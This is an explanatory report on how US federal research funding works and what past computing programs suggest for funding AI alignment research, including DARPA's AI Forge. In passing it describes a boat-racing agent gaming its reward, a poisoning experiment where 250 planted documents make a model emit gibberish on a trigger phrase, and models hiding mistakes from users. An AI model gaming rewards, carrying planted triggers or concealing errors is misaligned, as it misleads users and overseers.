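# Lessons from federal computing research programs for funding AI alignment research

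## How federal research money works, and what alignment research is

Since the early 1960s the United States government has paid universities, companies and its own laboratories to do research on computing. It has done so in several ways, including projects picked by individual officials, central plans, budgets that agencies draw up together, prizes, shared machines and joint programs with industry. AI alignment research, a much younger field, is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when no one can check every action. AI companies and private donors have paid for most of it, but federal agencies have begun to fund research close to it, chiefly through AI Forge, a program for university researchers that started in 2026. The older computing programs are useful precedents, though some of their methods failed, and a method that suits one alignment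 problem may not suit another.

### From the President's request to an appropriation

Each federal agency plans its research spending within its own budget, and officials add up these amounts afterwards to get the "federal research budget", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), a guide for members of Congress. There is no central research fund, so anyone who wants the government to spend more on a subject has to persuade a particular agency or the people who set its budget.

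A fiscal year starts on October 1, and work on its budget begins about 18 months earlier. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget staff, sends agencies guidance on priorities and spending levels. For fiscal 2019, for example, OMB told agencies to request no more than the previous year's budget had projected for them. Agencies usually submit their requests in September, 13 months before the fiscal year starts. OMB's examiners review the requests, and OMB returns its decisions in a step called passback. An agency can appeal these decisions to OMB's director and sometimes to the President. The President must send Congress the full request by the first Monday in February, though the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025) notes that the law sets no penalty for lateness.

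Congress then sets its own funding levels. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of university computing research, describes the steps in a short guide, *Federal Budgeting and Appropriations Process*. Each chamber has 12 appropriations subcommittees, which hold hearings and draft spending bills. The House and Senate versions usually differ, so the chambers negotiate a common text, pass it and send it to the President to sign. If they cannot agree by October 1, they need a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually keeps agencies at their previous funding level and often bars them from starting new programs.

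The President's budget request does not bind Congress. For fiscal 2026, the President asked to cut NSF's research money by 55%, but Congress cut the agency's appropriation by 3%, leaving it with more than twice what the President had requested. The President also proposed cutting Department of Energy research by 16%, and Congress cut it by 0.4%. A proposed cut is therefore weak evidence that a program will shrink, although it can unsettle the people who depend on the money.

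An appropriation permits an agency to spend money, which OMB releases in portions, often by quarter. The agency then divides the money among programs and projects, and may move limited sums from one purpose to another. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the President may hold money back for a time or ask Congress to cancel it.

This process is slow compared with the pace of AI development. A research need that an official notices in April 2026 would normally enter the budget request for fiscal 2028, and no money would arrive before October 2027. Agencies can move sooner when they have funds that Congress has not tied to a narrow purpose. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a program on interpretability and related subjects under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA held a workshop with eight AI companies in January 2026 and had published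 a research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), by June.

### The agencies and the White House offices above them

The Defense Department, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War, gets by far the largest share of federal research money. It accounted for 62% of the research money the President requested for fiscal 2026, compared with 9% for the Department of Energy and 2% for NSF. Most of the defense money pays for developing and testing military equipment. DARPA is a small part of the department and has no laboratories of its own. It pays companies and universities to attempt projects that may well fail but would matter a great deal to the military if they worked.

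NSF mainly supports basic research at universities, which adds to knowledge without a particular product in view. It puts more than $700 million a year into AI, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*. In 2026 it launched X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative for large scientific bets. The initiative's leaders discuss it with Ruiz (2026) in *A New Model for Science Funding*.

The Department of Energy owns national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and it funds much of the country's physical science. Its spending on AI often pays for the use of AI in other sciences. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, looked at 12 projects in a recent announcement of Energy Department awards and found "AI" in the names of half. One is about chemical separations and another is about the subsurface. Projects like these count as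 AI research in a budget table, but they are not research on whether AI systems do what people intend.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and standards, largely with its own staff. Its AI center tests models for capabilities that could threaten national security, for example in cybersecurity or chemical weapons. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

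On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order kept the existing legal definition of the technology, and Giella found that agencies still mix the two terms. Because of the order, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) changed its name to the longer one above, so CAISI and CAISSI are the same office.

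OMB can lower or rewrite any of these agencies' budget requests before Congress sees them, and it can review what agency officials plan to tell Congress. It cannot give an agency money that Congress has not appropriated. A few agencies have a legal right to send their requests straight to Congress, which lets members see what OMB changed.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is much weaker. Congress created it in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the previous science advisory structure. By law, its director advises the President, helps OMB review research budgets and helps coordinate the agencies' programs (Blevins 2023, *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*). Its own appropriation for fiscal 2023 was $7.96 million, about enough to cover the office's running costs. The director also chairs the National Science and Technology Council, where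 agencies coordinate their science policy, according to the White House's *Office of Science and Technology Policy*. Some experts have complained that this council has too little authority over the agencies, according to an older Congressional Research Service report.

The complaint is consistent with how federal research is funded. OSTP can list interpretability as a priority, but an agency still has to ask for the money, OMB has to leave it in the request, and Congress has to vote for it. The same limit applies to the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research under the council. Member agencies report their computing budgets to NITRD for a shared table called a budget crosscut, but each agency keeps its own money.

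### From a solicitation to an award

Once an agency has money for a subject, it publishes a solicitation, which is a notice of what it wants to fund and how to apply. The next steps depend on the agency.

NSF normally uses peer review. Researchers submit proposals, and an NSF program officer asks outside scientists in the same field who have no conflicts of interest to review them. The reviewers consider each proposal's scientific merit and likely benefit to society. They write comments and give ratings, and often meet as a panel to compare proposals. The program officer treats the ratings as advice, weighs them along with matters such as the balance between topics, and recommends which proposals to fund. A more senior official approves the choice. Peer review gives an agency advice from experts it could not afford to keep on staff, but it requires enough experts with no stake in the result,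 who can be hard to find in a small new field.

A DARPA program manager, usually a scientist or engineer on a term of a few years, chooses a goal, persuades the agency's leaders to back it and writes the solicitation around it. Reviewers, mostly from inside government, check proposals against published criteria. The manager then selects teams that together might reach the goal, and can redirect or drop a team during the work. An NSF grantee, by contrast, usually picks the question and then works on it for years with little interference.

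AI Forge differs somewhat from both patterns. Each university may send one abstract of up to five pages to Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the program. GovSignals, the company that runs the program's online platform, says on its website, *About AI Forge*, that a Governing Council chooses which teams may pitch and then which of them to fund. The winners get 12 months and, in the first round, a budget of up to $1.5 million.

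The legal form of an award affects how much control the government keeps over the work. A grant supports work that serves a public purpose, and the agency mostly stays out of it. For example, NSF might give a professor a grant to study how neural networks store facts. If agency staff expected to take a substantial part in the study, NSF would use a cooperative agreement instead. A contract buys something for the government's own use, such as a testing tool for NIST staff to run, and is subject to extensive procurement rules.

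Congress also lets certain agencies make agreements, called "other transactions", that are exempt from most of those rules. DARPA has had this power since 1989. The two sides can negotiate terms on patents, payment and accounting that a standard contract would fix in advance, which helps attract companies that do not normally work for the government. A university in AI Forge deals with the government indirectly, through a subcontract it negotiates with Riverside Research.

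### Alignment, interpretability and robustness

Engineers choose a measurable objective for a modern AI system, and an automatic process adjusts the numbers inside the system until it scores well, so no one writes out its behavior line by line. The objective may not match what the engineers wanted. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a boat collecting points would also finish the race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, but the program still outscored human players on average.

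DARPA describes such cases as "failures of intent". The boat is an example of goal misspecification, where the training objective leaves out part of what people meant. DARPA also lists goal misgeneralization, where a system behaves well in training but goes badly wrong in a new situation. Anyone watching the screen could see that the boat was not racing, but alignment researchers worry more about systems that do more work than people can check, or that know more about a task than the people who set it.

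Interpretability research tries to explain an AI system's behavior, mainly from its internal workings. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied one of those models as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began a second line, they found internal activity that represented a possible rhyme, "rabbit". When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". This test makes the explanation convincing because it shows that the activity influenced the line. Many interpretability methods show only that an internal feature and a behavior occur together, and DARPA wants methods that identify which mechanism causes a decision. DARPA's definition of interpretability is also broader than the usual one, since it includes tracing a failure from a system's outward behavior when researchers have no access to its internal workings.

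Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone deliberately attacks it. An attacker can, for example, plant documents in the text a model learns from. In an experiment published in October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. A poisoned model may fail even though its designers gave it a good objective, whereas the boat program failed without an attacker because its designers had asked for the wrong thing.

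AI Forge has three research areas: interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. None is called alignment, although the agenda discusses misaligned goals at several points. Finding out how much the government spends on alignment therefore requires looking at what the projects do rather than at the names of the research areas.

### Main programs and laws by date

- **1962:** ARPA, as DARPA was then known, opens an office for computing research.
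- **1983:** DARPA starts Strategic Computing, a ten-year plan for machine intelligence.
- **1987:** American chip makers form Sematech, a research consortium that the government helps to fund.
- **1991:** Congress passes the High-Performance Computing Act, which creates the program now called NITRD.
- **2004:** DARPA holds its first Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles.
- **2021:** The National AI Initiative Act, a law to coordinate federal AI research, passes in January.
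- **2026:** DARPA and NSF begin AI Forge with NIST's AI center.

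## What makes an alignment problem neglected

A research problem is neglected when it gets much less money or talent than its importance and tractability together justify, and its neglectedness is the size of that gap. Importance is how much society would gain from a solution, and tractability is how much closer to a solution another dollar or researcher would bring the field.

Suppose a solution is worth W dollars to society, and total spending of x dollars gives a probability P(x) of finding it. One more dollar then adds W × P′(x) dollars of expected value, where P′(x) is the resulting rise in probability. Spending is too low if this is more than the dollar would add in its best other use. The problem is neglected if spending would have to rise a great deal before the two values were equal.

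The made-up problems below would each be worth $10 billion if solved.

| Problem | Spending so far | Rise in chance of success from another $10 million | Expected value of that $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | 1 percentage point | $100 million |
| B | $2 billion | 0.05 points | $5 million |
| C | nothing | 0.01 points | $1 million |

Only A is neglected. B matters just as much, but funding has already produced most of the progress it can. Nobody works on C, and for now that is the right decision. Many charitable donors call a problem neglected whenever people spend little on it, and judge its importance and tractability separately. By that looser definition, C is neglected too. The looser definition is easier to measure, because nobody knows P(x) for a real alignment problem, but it can lead a funder to pay for hopeless work.

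The economic case for public money has four premises: companies do too little research because rivals can use the knowledge it produces; some alignment research produces such knowledge; officials can identify and fund that research; and their money adds to private money instead of replacing it.

### Why companies may spend too little

A company that pays for research seldom keeps all the benefit, because rivals read the paper, hire the researchers or work out the method from the finished product. The economist Richard Nelson applied this point to basic science in 1959. A company weighs the cost of a study only against its own expected profit, so it turns down some studies that would be worth their cost to society. Kenneth Arrow added in 1962 that knowledge is hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge what a discovery is worth until they know it, and then they have no need to pay. He also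 argued that companies avoid risky research whose risks society as a whole could bear. Both economists expected companies to underinvest most in basic research.

AI products also harm people who neither make nor buy them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-made intimate images of people who never consented to them. The harm falls on the people depicted, so the developer has too little reason to pay for research that would prevent it. Competition makes this worse, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

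A developer may invest too little in safety even when the harm falls on its paying customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancellations, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency's own safety training helps only that agency, while the developer's training helps all of them. But the developer trains the model before negotiating fees, so the agencies keep part of the gain. For example, extra training might cost the developer $12 million and save five agencies $4 million each. If the developer can recover only half of that $20 million in fees, it would lose $2 million on the training, so it skips it.

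In the same model, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot helps each one take business from the others. The developer, whose work everyone shares, is therefore the most likely to underinvest. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only errors that more training data can reduce.

These arguments are mostly theoretical. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and that the concern rested on economic principles and evidence from other fields. Tsoy's model makes the reasoning more precise but does not measure what any company spends.

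AI companies have reasons to do alignment research even without public funding. Customers pay for models that follow instructions, and the leading companies employ alignment teams larger than almost any university group. Some also have duties beyond profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation that must balance its stockholders' interests against those of the people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally has the power to elect a majority of its board.

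This objection is strong against the claim that companies neglect alignment as a whole, but it is a weaker guide to what they will keep funding. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. A duty to balance interests also leaves managers wide discretion over which studies to fund, and it does nothing to stop a less careful competitor.

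### Which alignment research spills over

The argument from spillovers applies only to findings that other developers can use. A general method for detecting hidden goals would help every developer, but fixing a fault in one company's model may help nobody else. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for advanced AI, similarly distinguishes incremental from primary research. Primary research has large upfront costs and large spillovers, which is the usual justification for public grants. The study concludes that the market probably supplies too little exploratory safety research, but it leaves open how much of the needed safety work is exploratory.

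Underinvestment alone does not show that grants are the best remedy. The insurance study suggests that a law requiring developers to buy insurance from a jointly owned insurer could push them to fund shared safety research. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard also raises investment, although a strict one may drive the developer out of the market. A standard works best when officials know what to require, but for many alignment problems nobody has yet found a method that they could mandate.

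In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. Other developers adopted it, and it became a standard step in making commercial chatbots. The knowledge spilled over, as Nelson would have expected, but it also made AI products more useful and profitable. Critics of alignment funding therefore argue that such work can speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe.

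Research's effects on safety and on capabilities are hard to separate. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power. They would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, though they concede that they cannot define the boundary precisely. Under their rule, much of what companies call alignment research could count as capabilities research.

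The overlap also affects how safely a funder can commit money in advance. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. That result depends on assumptions about how fast safety research reduces danger, so it is only an illustration. Gan also finds that fixing the safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work does little harm, unless safety research also advances capability.

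Some alignment research can also speed up AI development, and a funder can subtract the harm from that when estimating a project's value. The adjustment would be large for a new training technique and probably small for a way to check whether an explanation of a model is correct. Companies already have good reason to fund work that makes their products more capable, so the work they leave undone is likely to speed up AI development less.

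### Whether officials choose well, and whether their money adds anything

AI companies know more about current models than officials do. They see failures before the public does and can change a research plan in days, while an official who notices the same failure may wait 18 months for a new appropriation. The government would probably do worse than the companies at solving the companies' own most pressing problems.

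Officials can identify neglected problems more easily by looking for useful work that companies have reason to avoid. They still need technical advice, and the people best able to give it often work for those companies. DARPA chose AI Forge's problems with help from AI companies, though it says the problems lack immediate commercial applications. Such advice can keep officials from funding work that the labs have already finished. But a company has little reason to suggest a study that might embarrass it, so officials also need advice from people without a stake in its sales.

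Public money may also displace private money. If a government puts $10 million into a problem and private funders respond by withdrawing $4 million, the problem gains only $6 million. A company might cancel a study that a university will now do at public expense, or a donor might decide that a grantee no longer needs help. The field as a whole still gains the full $10 million if the withdrawn money goes to another neglected alignment problem, but only $6 million if it goes to something outside the field, such as a company's marketing.

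Displacement can also happen through hiring. There were 1,250 AI safety researchers worldwide in 2025, by one rough estimate, and new ones take years to train. A grant used to hire one of them away from a similar project may only raise salaries. The same grant adds more if it pays to train a student or hire a mathematician who would otherwise have worked on something else.

Nobody can say how much public funding displaces private funding in alignment research, because companies do not regularly publish what they would have spent without public grants. Displacement is most likely for work with a clear commercial use and for applicants whom private donors already want to support. Before awarding a grant, an official can at least ask which company or donor turned the project down and why.

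### If AI systems do the research

AI systems may soon do much of the alignment research, which would make a five-year grant to a human team look like a poor use of money. According to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though it did none of that work with full autonomy.

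Estimates of how much AI speeds up research differ. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below 50% after accounting for the extra computing power Anthropic would have bought to make use of its faster researchers. In one of Tadepalli's equations, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. By that equation, if AI quadruples a laboratory's research labor but its computing power stays the same, progress only about doubles (4^0.55 ≈ 2.1).

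If alignment research works similarly, automation will make computing time scarcer relative to labor. Public money would still be useful, but more of it should pay for computing. AI systems may also be worse at safety research than at other research. The weekly AI newsletter *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Using a model for alignment research also requires a way to check its results, which is itself an alignment problem. The prospect of automation is therefore a good reason to prefer short grants that funders can redirect, but a weaker reason to stop funding people.

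### What companies, donors and governments spend

No published figure covers all spending on alignment, and the available estimates measure different things. Anthropic published one of the few figures from inside a company in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post about its use of computing power. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure covers one week and leaves out salaries. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, as IT之家 reported, so the share does not measure the company's total safety effort.

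Staff numbers are an incomplete measure of neglect because they leave out computing. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Publications are easier to count, but *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), which measures the safety share of companies' published research, warns that this share may be a poor guide to their actual priorities. The share also excludes unpublished research.

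Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Donors in the effective altruism movement, who paid for much of the early field, spent about $40 million in 2019. In 2025 the main private donors gave roughly $550 million, including about $400 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). If they carry out their plans, they could give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals are for AI safety broadly defined, including policy work and training programs, and they count some money twice when one funder gives through another.

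Governments have committed less. Five of the larger public commitments recorded by June 2026, before AI Forge's first awards, total about $310 million over several years. The UK's AI Security Institute accounts for $159 million of that and NSF for $20 million, though the institute also tests models.

Funding estimates for interpretability alone are less reliable. Grants labeled as interpretability total only about $1 million in one public tally, yet the number of papers on the internal workings of models rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. The tally therefore misses most of the spending on this research. Companies fund some of it through their own teams, and universities fund some through general research grants.

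Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison between spending on safety work and other spending on AI development. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, less than a third of which went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If research and development took two thirds, it cost about $5.9 billion. If the 6% share from July also held earlier in the year, safety work used about $360 million of that computing and other research and development used about $5.6 billion, nearly 16 times as much.

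On these assumptions, Anthropic's safety computing over six months cost about two thirds of what the main private donors gave in all of 2025. An AI Forge award of $1.5 million would pay for a little over an hour of the company's research computing. Public money therefore cannot matter much unless it goes to problems on which the companies spend almost nothing. The gap may also be widening. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

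Whether an alignment problem is neglected depends on how much another dollar would achieve on it, which field-wide totals don't measure. A ratio of 16 to 1 does not prove neglect, because developing a large model is expensive, while a good safety study may need only a few researchers and a small model.

### Three cases

Alignment research that helps companies sell AI systems is important but not neglected. A bank will not buy a system that ignores instructions, so developers work hard on getting models to follow them. Developers may still do somewhat less of this work than would be ideal, for the reasons in Tsoy's model. A public grant for the same work would probably displace company money, and it would also carry the highest risk of speeding up capabilities. The exception is a commercial problem with a part that no single company can profit from, such as a test that lets buyers compare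 models from different developers.

An alignment problem may be neglected because the companies able to study it have reasons not to publish the results. For example, a chatbot developer has the conversation records, staff and money to study whether its product makes lonely teenagers dependent on it, but a bad result could reduce sales or help someone suing the company. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that such incentives may keep companies from studying harms thoroughly or publicizing what they find. The paper cites lawsuits accusing the chatbot company Character.ai of encouraging self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to its bots.

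The same incentive applies to alignment, for example to a study of how often a model hides mistakes from its users. A company may have paid for the study and kept the results private. Other developers and the public then learn nothing from it, and the problem remains neglected even though spending on it looks adequate. Companies do publish some unflattering results. Anthropic disclosed its own 6% figure and helped show that 250 planted documents could corrupt a model. An official therefore has to consider whether companies would publish the particular finding in question. Funding outside researchers may not be enough, since they often need access to the model or to records that only the company holds.

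**Theory with no near-term product.** A mathematician might ask under what conditions a model that behaves well on every task people can check will also behave well on tasks nobody can check. An answer would help every developer, but it could take many years and nobody could patent it. Nelson's argument fits this case better than the other two, and the British government's Alignment Project is open to theoretical work of this kind.

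For theoretical research, low spending is still weak evidence of neglect, because funders may have good reasons to stay away. After about 2020, donors turned from abstract theories of intelligent agents to experiments on real models. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had pioneered the theoretical work, moved from technical research to policy and public communication. The donors may have been impatient, or they may have judged correctly that another dollar would achieve little, as with problem C in the table. A funder can find out which by paying a few theorists to turn a vague question into precise ones and asking skeptics to judge whether anyone could answer them.

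## Program managers who choose and steer projects

Under peer review, a research idea that divides experts often loses to one they all find acceptable. The ARPA model, named after DARPA's original title, lets one program manager back a disputed idea and stop the work if it goes badly. ARPA funded much of the early research on interactive computing this way, and governments have since copied the method for energy, health and national intelligence. Its results depend heavily on the manager's judgment, which is a particular worry in alignment research, where specialists disagree about what progress looks like.

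### How the model works

DARPA employs about 100 program managers. When there were fewer, they liked to call themselves "75 entrepreneurs held together by a common travel agent", according to *ARPA and SCI*, an essay on the agency's history. The best records of how program managers choose and steer projects come from ARPA-E, an energy research agency that Congress created in 2007 and modeled on DARPA. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) draws on ARPA-E's internal files.

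ARPA-E hires technical experts as program managers for three years, outside the normal civil service rules. Because they cannot make a career at the agency, they have little reason to make safe choices to protect their records. Each new manager designs a program around a technical target. In 2010, for example, a $35 million program funded work on electric car batteries that would cost $250 or less per kilowatt-hour, when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800 to $1,200.

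Applicants send a short concept paper, and the agency encourages some of them to write a full proposal. Outside experts score and comment on the full proposals, and applicants can reply. The manager then recommends a set of projects to the agency's director, who nearly always agrees. A good set may leave out some high-scoring proposals to cover a wider range of approaches. The battery program chose 9 of 74 proposals, including new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium, so that one approach might succeed where another failed.

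The manager and each team agree on milestones before funding begins. If a team falls behind, the manager can give it more time, cut its budget or end the project. Managers also try to build a community among the separate teams. At DARPA, they often hold group progress reviews, where researchers can question one another's results and get to know people working on related problems.

### Licklider and time-sharing

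In 1962 ARPA hired J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, to run its new computing office. Most computer users then handed over a stack of punched cards and waited hours for a printout. Licklider had argued in a 1960 essay, *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, that people should instead work through problems with a computer in something like a conversation. Computers were too expensive for each person to have one, so his idea required time-sharing, in which a computer switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves.

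Licklider had a budget of roughly $10 million a year and few superiors to consult. He looked for people who shared his goal, many of whom he already knew. His largest new project was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which received about $2 million in 1963. He also supported groups at Berkeley, Stanford and Carnegie Tech. He had inherited a contract with the System Development Corporation in California, and he pushed the company to convert the large military computer it ran to time-sharing. In April 1963 he wrote to his grantees, addressing them as members of an "Intergalactic Computer Network", and urged them to make their systems work together.

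He left in 1964, after less than two years. By the end of the decade time-sharing was a commercial business, and several of the universities he had supported were the leading centers of computer science.

A group at MIT had demonstrated a working time-sharing system in 1961, before Licklider joined ARPA. He turned a few experiments into a national research effort, probably years sooner than the universities could have with their own money. The closest parallel in alignment would be a program manager who finds a method that works on small models and pays several groups to develop it, rather than one who sets out to solve alignment as a whole.

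### How ARPA's managers got a network built

By 1966 Robert Taylor was running the same office. He had three terminals in his room at the Pentagon, each connected to a different distant computer with its own commands. He wanted one network to connect all the computers ARPA paid for. By his own account, he got $1 million for it from ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, in a conversation of about 20 minutes.

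Taylor wanted Lawrence Roberts, an engineer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to build the network, but Roberts turned the job down. Taylor asked Herzfeld to remind the laboratory's director that ARPA supplied more than half of the lab's funding, and Roberts soon changed his mind.

The researchers who were to use the network were not keen on it either. When Taylor and Roberts presented the plan at a meeting in Michigan in 1967, several researchers objected that their computers were already overloaded. They did not want strangers using the machines, or their own programmers spending months on network software. Wesley Clark, one of the researchers, suggested putting a small extra computer at each site to handle the traffic. Roberts adopted the idea, which removed much of the burden. He also let the sites know that ARPA would be slow to buy new computers for anyone who had not first tried using the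 machines on the network.

The first ARPANET message went from the University of California, Los Angeles, to the Stanford Research Institute on October 29, 1969. The network had four sites by the end of the year.

If the funded sites had voted on the ARPANET, they might well have rejected or delayed it, because each site would have taken on the burden immediately while most of the benefit depended on other sites joining. Taylor and Roberts could override the sites' objections because their office paid for most of the computers involved. An alignment program manager would have similar influence over a university group, but hardly any over a leading AI company.

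### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for anyone proposing a research program. The agency still applies them to every proposed program, according to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*. The table lists the questions, slightly shortened from Airman Magazine's *AF Chief Scientist*, with answers for an invented interpretability proposal.

| Question | Answer |
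|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, without jargon? | Find out which methods of explaining AI models give correct explanations. |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | They suppress part of a model's internal activity and see whether its behavior changes. They can rarely check a whole explanation, because nobody knows the right answer. |
| What is new, and why will it succeed? | Engineers will train 40 models, each with a mechanism they planted, such as a rule that makes it misreport dates. Other teams will look for the mechanism without knowing what it is. |
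| Who cares? | Developers and government buyers, who could stop relying on methods that give plausible but wrong explanations. |
| What are the risks? | Planted mechanisms may be simpler than those that arise in ordinary training. |
| How much will it cost? | $3 million. |
| How long will it take? | Two years. |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | After a year, one method must find the mechanism in 15 of 20 small models. At the end, it must do so in 15 of 20 models a hundred times larger. |

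Comparing the last answer with the one about risks shows that a method could pass both exams and still fail on mechanisms that nobody planted. The manager might therefore add an exam in which teams predict how changes inside an ordinary model will alter its behavior. If no method passed the midterm exam, the manager could end the program or move the money to the team that came closest.

Heilmeier's questions work less well for theory. A mathematician trying to define what it means for a model to pursue a goal cannot honestly promise a result in 18 months, and may not know what a result would look like. AI researchers faced this problem under Heilmeier. Many were used to Licklider's open-ended support, but Heilmeier wanted to know what the military would get for its money.

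### What studies of the model have found

DARPA has rarely let outsiders study its files, so research on its managers relies mostly on interviews. The economist and engineer Erica Fuchs published one of the main studies in 2010. She interviewed DARPA staff and the researchers they funded, checked their accounts against documents, and followed work on using light instead of wires to carry data inside computers. She studied cases from before and after 2001, when a new director changed how the agency dealt with universities and companies.

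Fuchs found that DARPA managers learned about promising ideas from researchers rather than simply picking winners from above. They also put people with related ideas in touch and gave new lines of work enough credibility for companies and other agencies to invest in them. Interviews are a good way to learn how managers operate, but Fuchs had no comparable technologies that developed without DARPA managers, so her study cannot show how much difference they made.

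Funders can let scientists choose their own questions or give them a mission, and can supervise them closely or let them work alone. In *ARPA*, Fuchs (2019) contrasts DARPA with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder known for giving biologists long-term freedom. Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney (2019) argue that the ARPA model is best for "mission-oriented research on nascent S-curves within an inefficient innovation system". Technologies typically follow an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, and then levelling off. The curve is nascent before the quick stage begins, and an innovation system is inefficient if good ideas stall because nobody connects or funds them.

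Much of interpretability fits this description because its purpose is clear, its methods are young, and companies may not develop results for one another's benefit. Theoretical alignment research fits less well because some of it is so early that nobody can say which quantity should improve.

Only ARPA-E has supplied detailed numbers on its managers' choices. It asks outside experts to score every full proposal but lets its managers ignore the scores, so Goldstein and Kearney could compare the managers' choices with those peer review would have made. They examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%. They checked whether each funded project would have been chosen on average score alone, which in a program that funded nine projects meant ranking in the top nine. Of the 165 completed projects, which together had received $393 million, 55% would not have been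 chosen this way. Random selection would have put that figure near 69%, so the managers gave the reviewers' scores some weight but often overruled them.

Among proposals with the same average score, managers tended to prefer those that reviewers disagreed about. One enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal, while one hostile reviewer did little harm. Managers also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative".

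The projects with low scores did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and commercial interest, but this evidence is limited. After adjusting for award size and other differences, low-scoring projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, with a margin of error from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Goldstein and Kearney also could not observe what the high-scoring proposals that managers rejected would have achieved. And publications and patents within a few years are weak evidence of whether a project will change the energy system. The results suggest that managers' unusual choices did no obvious short-term damage.

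Managers also changed many projects after they began. The average project was planned for 2.2 years but lasted 2.7, and its award rose from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. So on average, managers added more time and money than they cut, despite the model's reputation for ruthlessness. An earlier paper, *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), found that managers responded more to poor results than to strong ones. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early results than others that ended up about the same size. Managers may have been right about which projects were weak, but losing support may also have hurt some that would have recovered.

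### Famous successes and disappointing copies

DARPA's reputation rests on a few inventions, including the ARPANET, satellite navigation and stealth aircraft. People forget most of the programs that failed, which makes DARPA's model look more reliable than it is. To estimate its success rate, a researcher would need a list of every program, including the failures, and some idea of what would have happened without them.

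Insiders write much of the history. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), who had all worked on DARPA's AI programs, credit the agency in *DARPA's Impact on AI* with the first self-driving cars and Siri, Apple's voice assistant. They admit that two big AI projects of the 1980s did not succeed but say these prepared the way for later ones. Official records may not be much more reliable. When two historians of the Strategic Computing program asked DARPA staff to name one program document that they could take at face value, the staff could not think of any.

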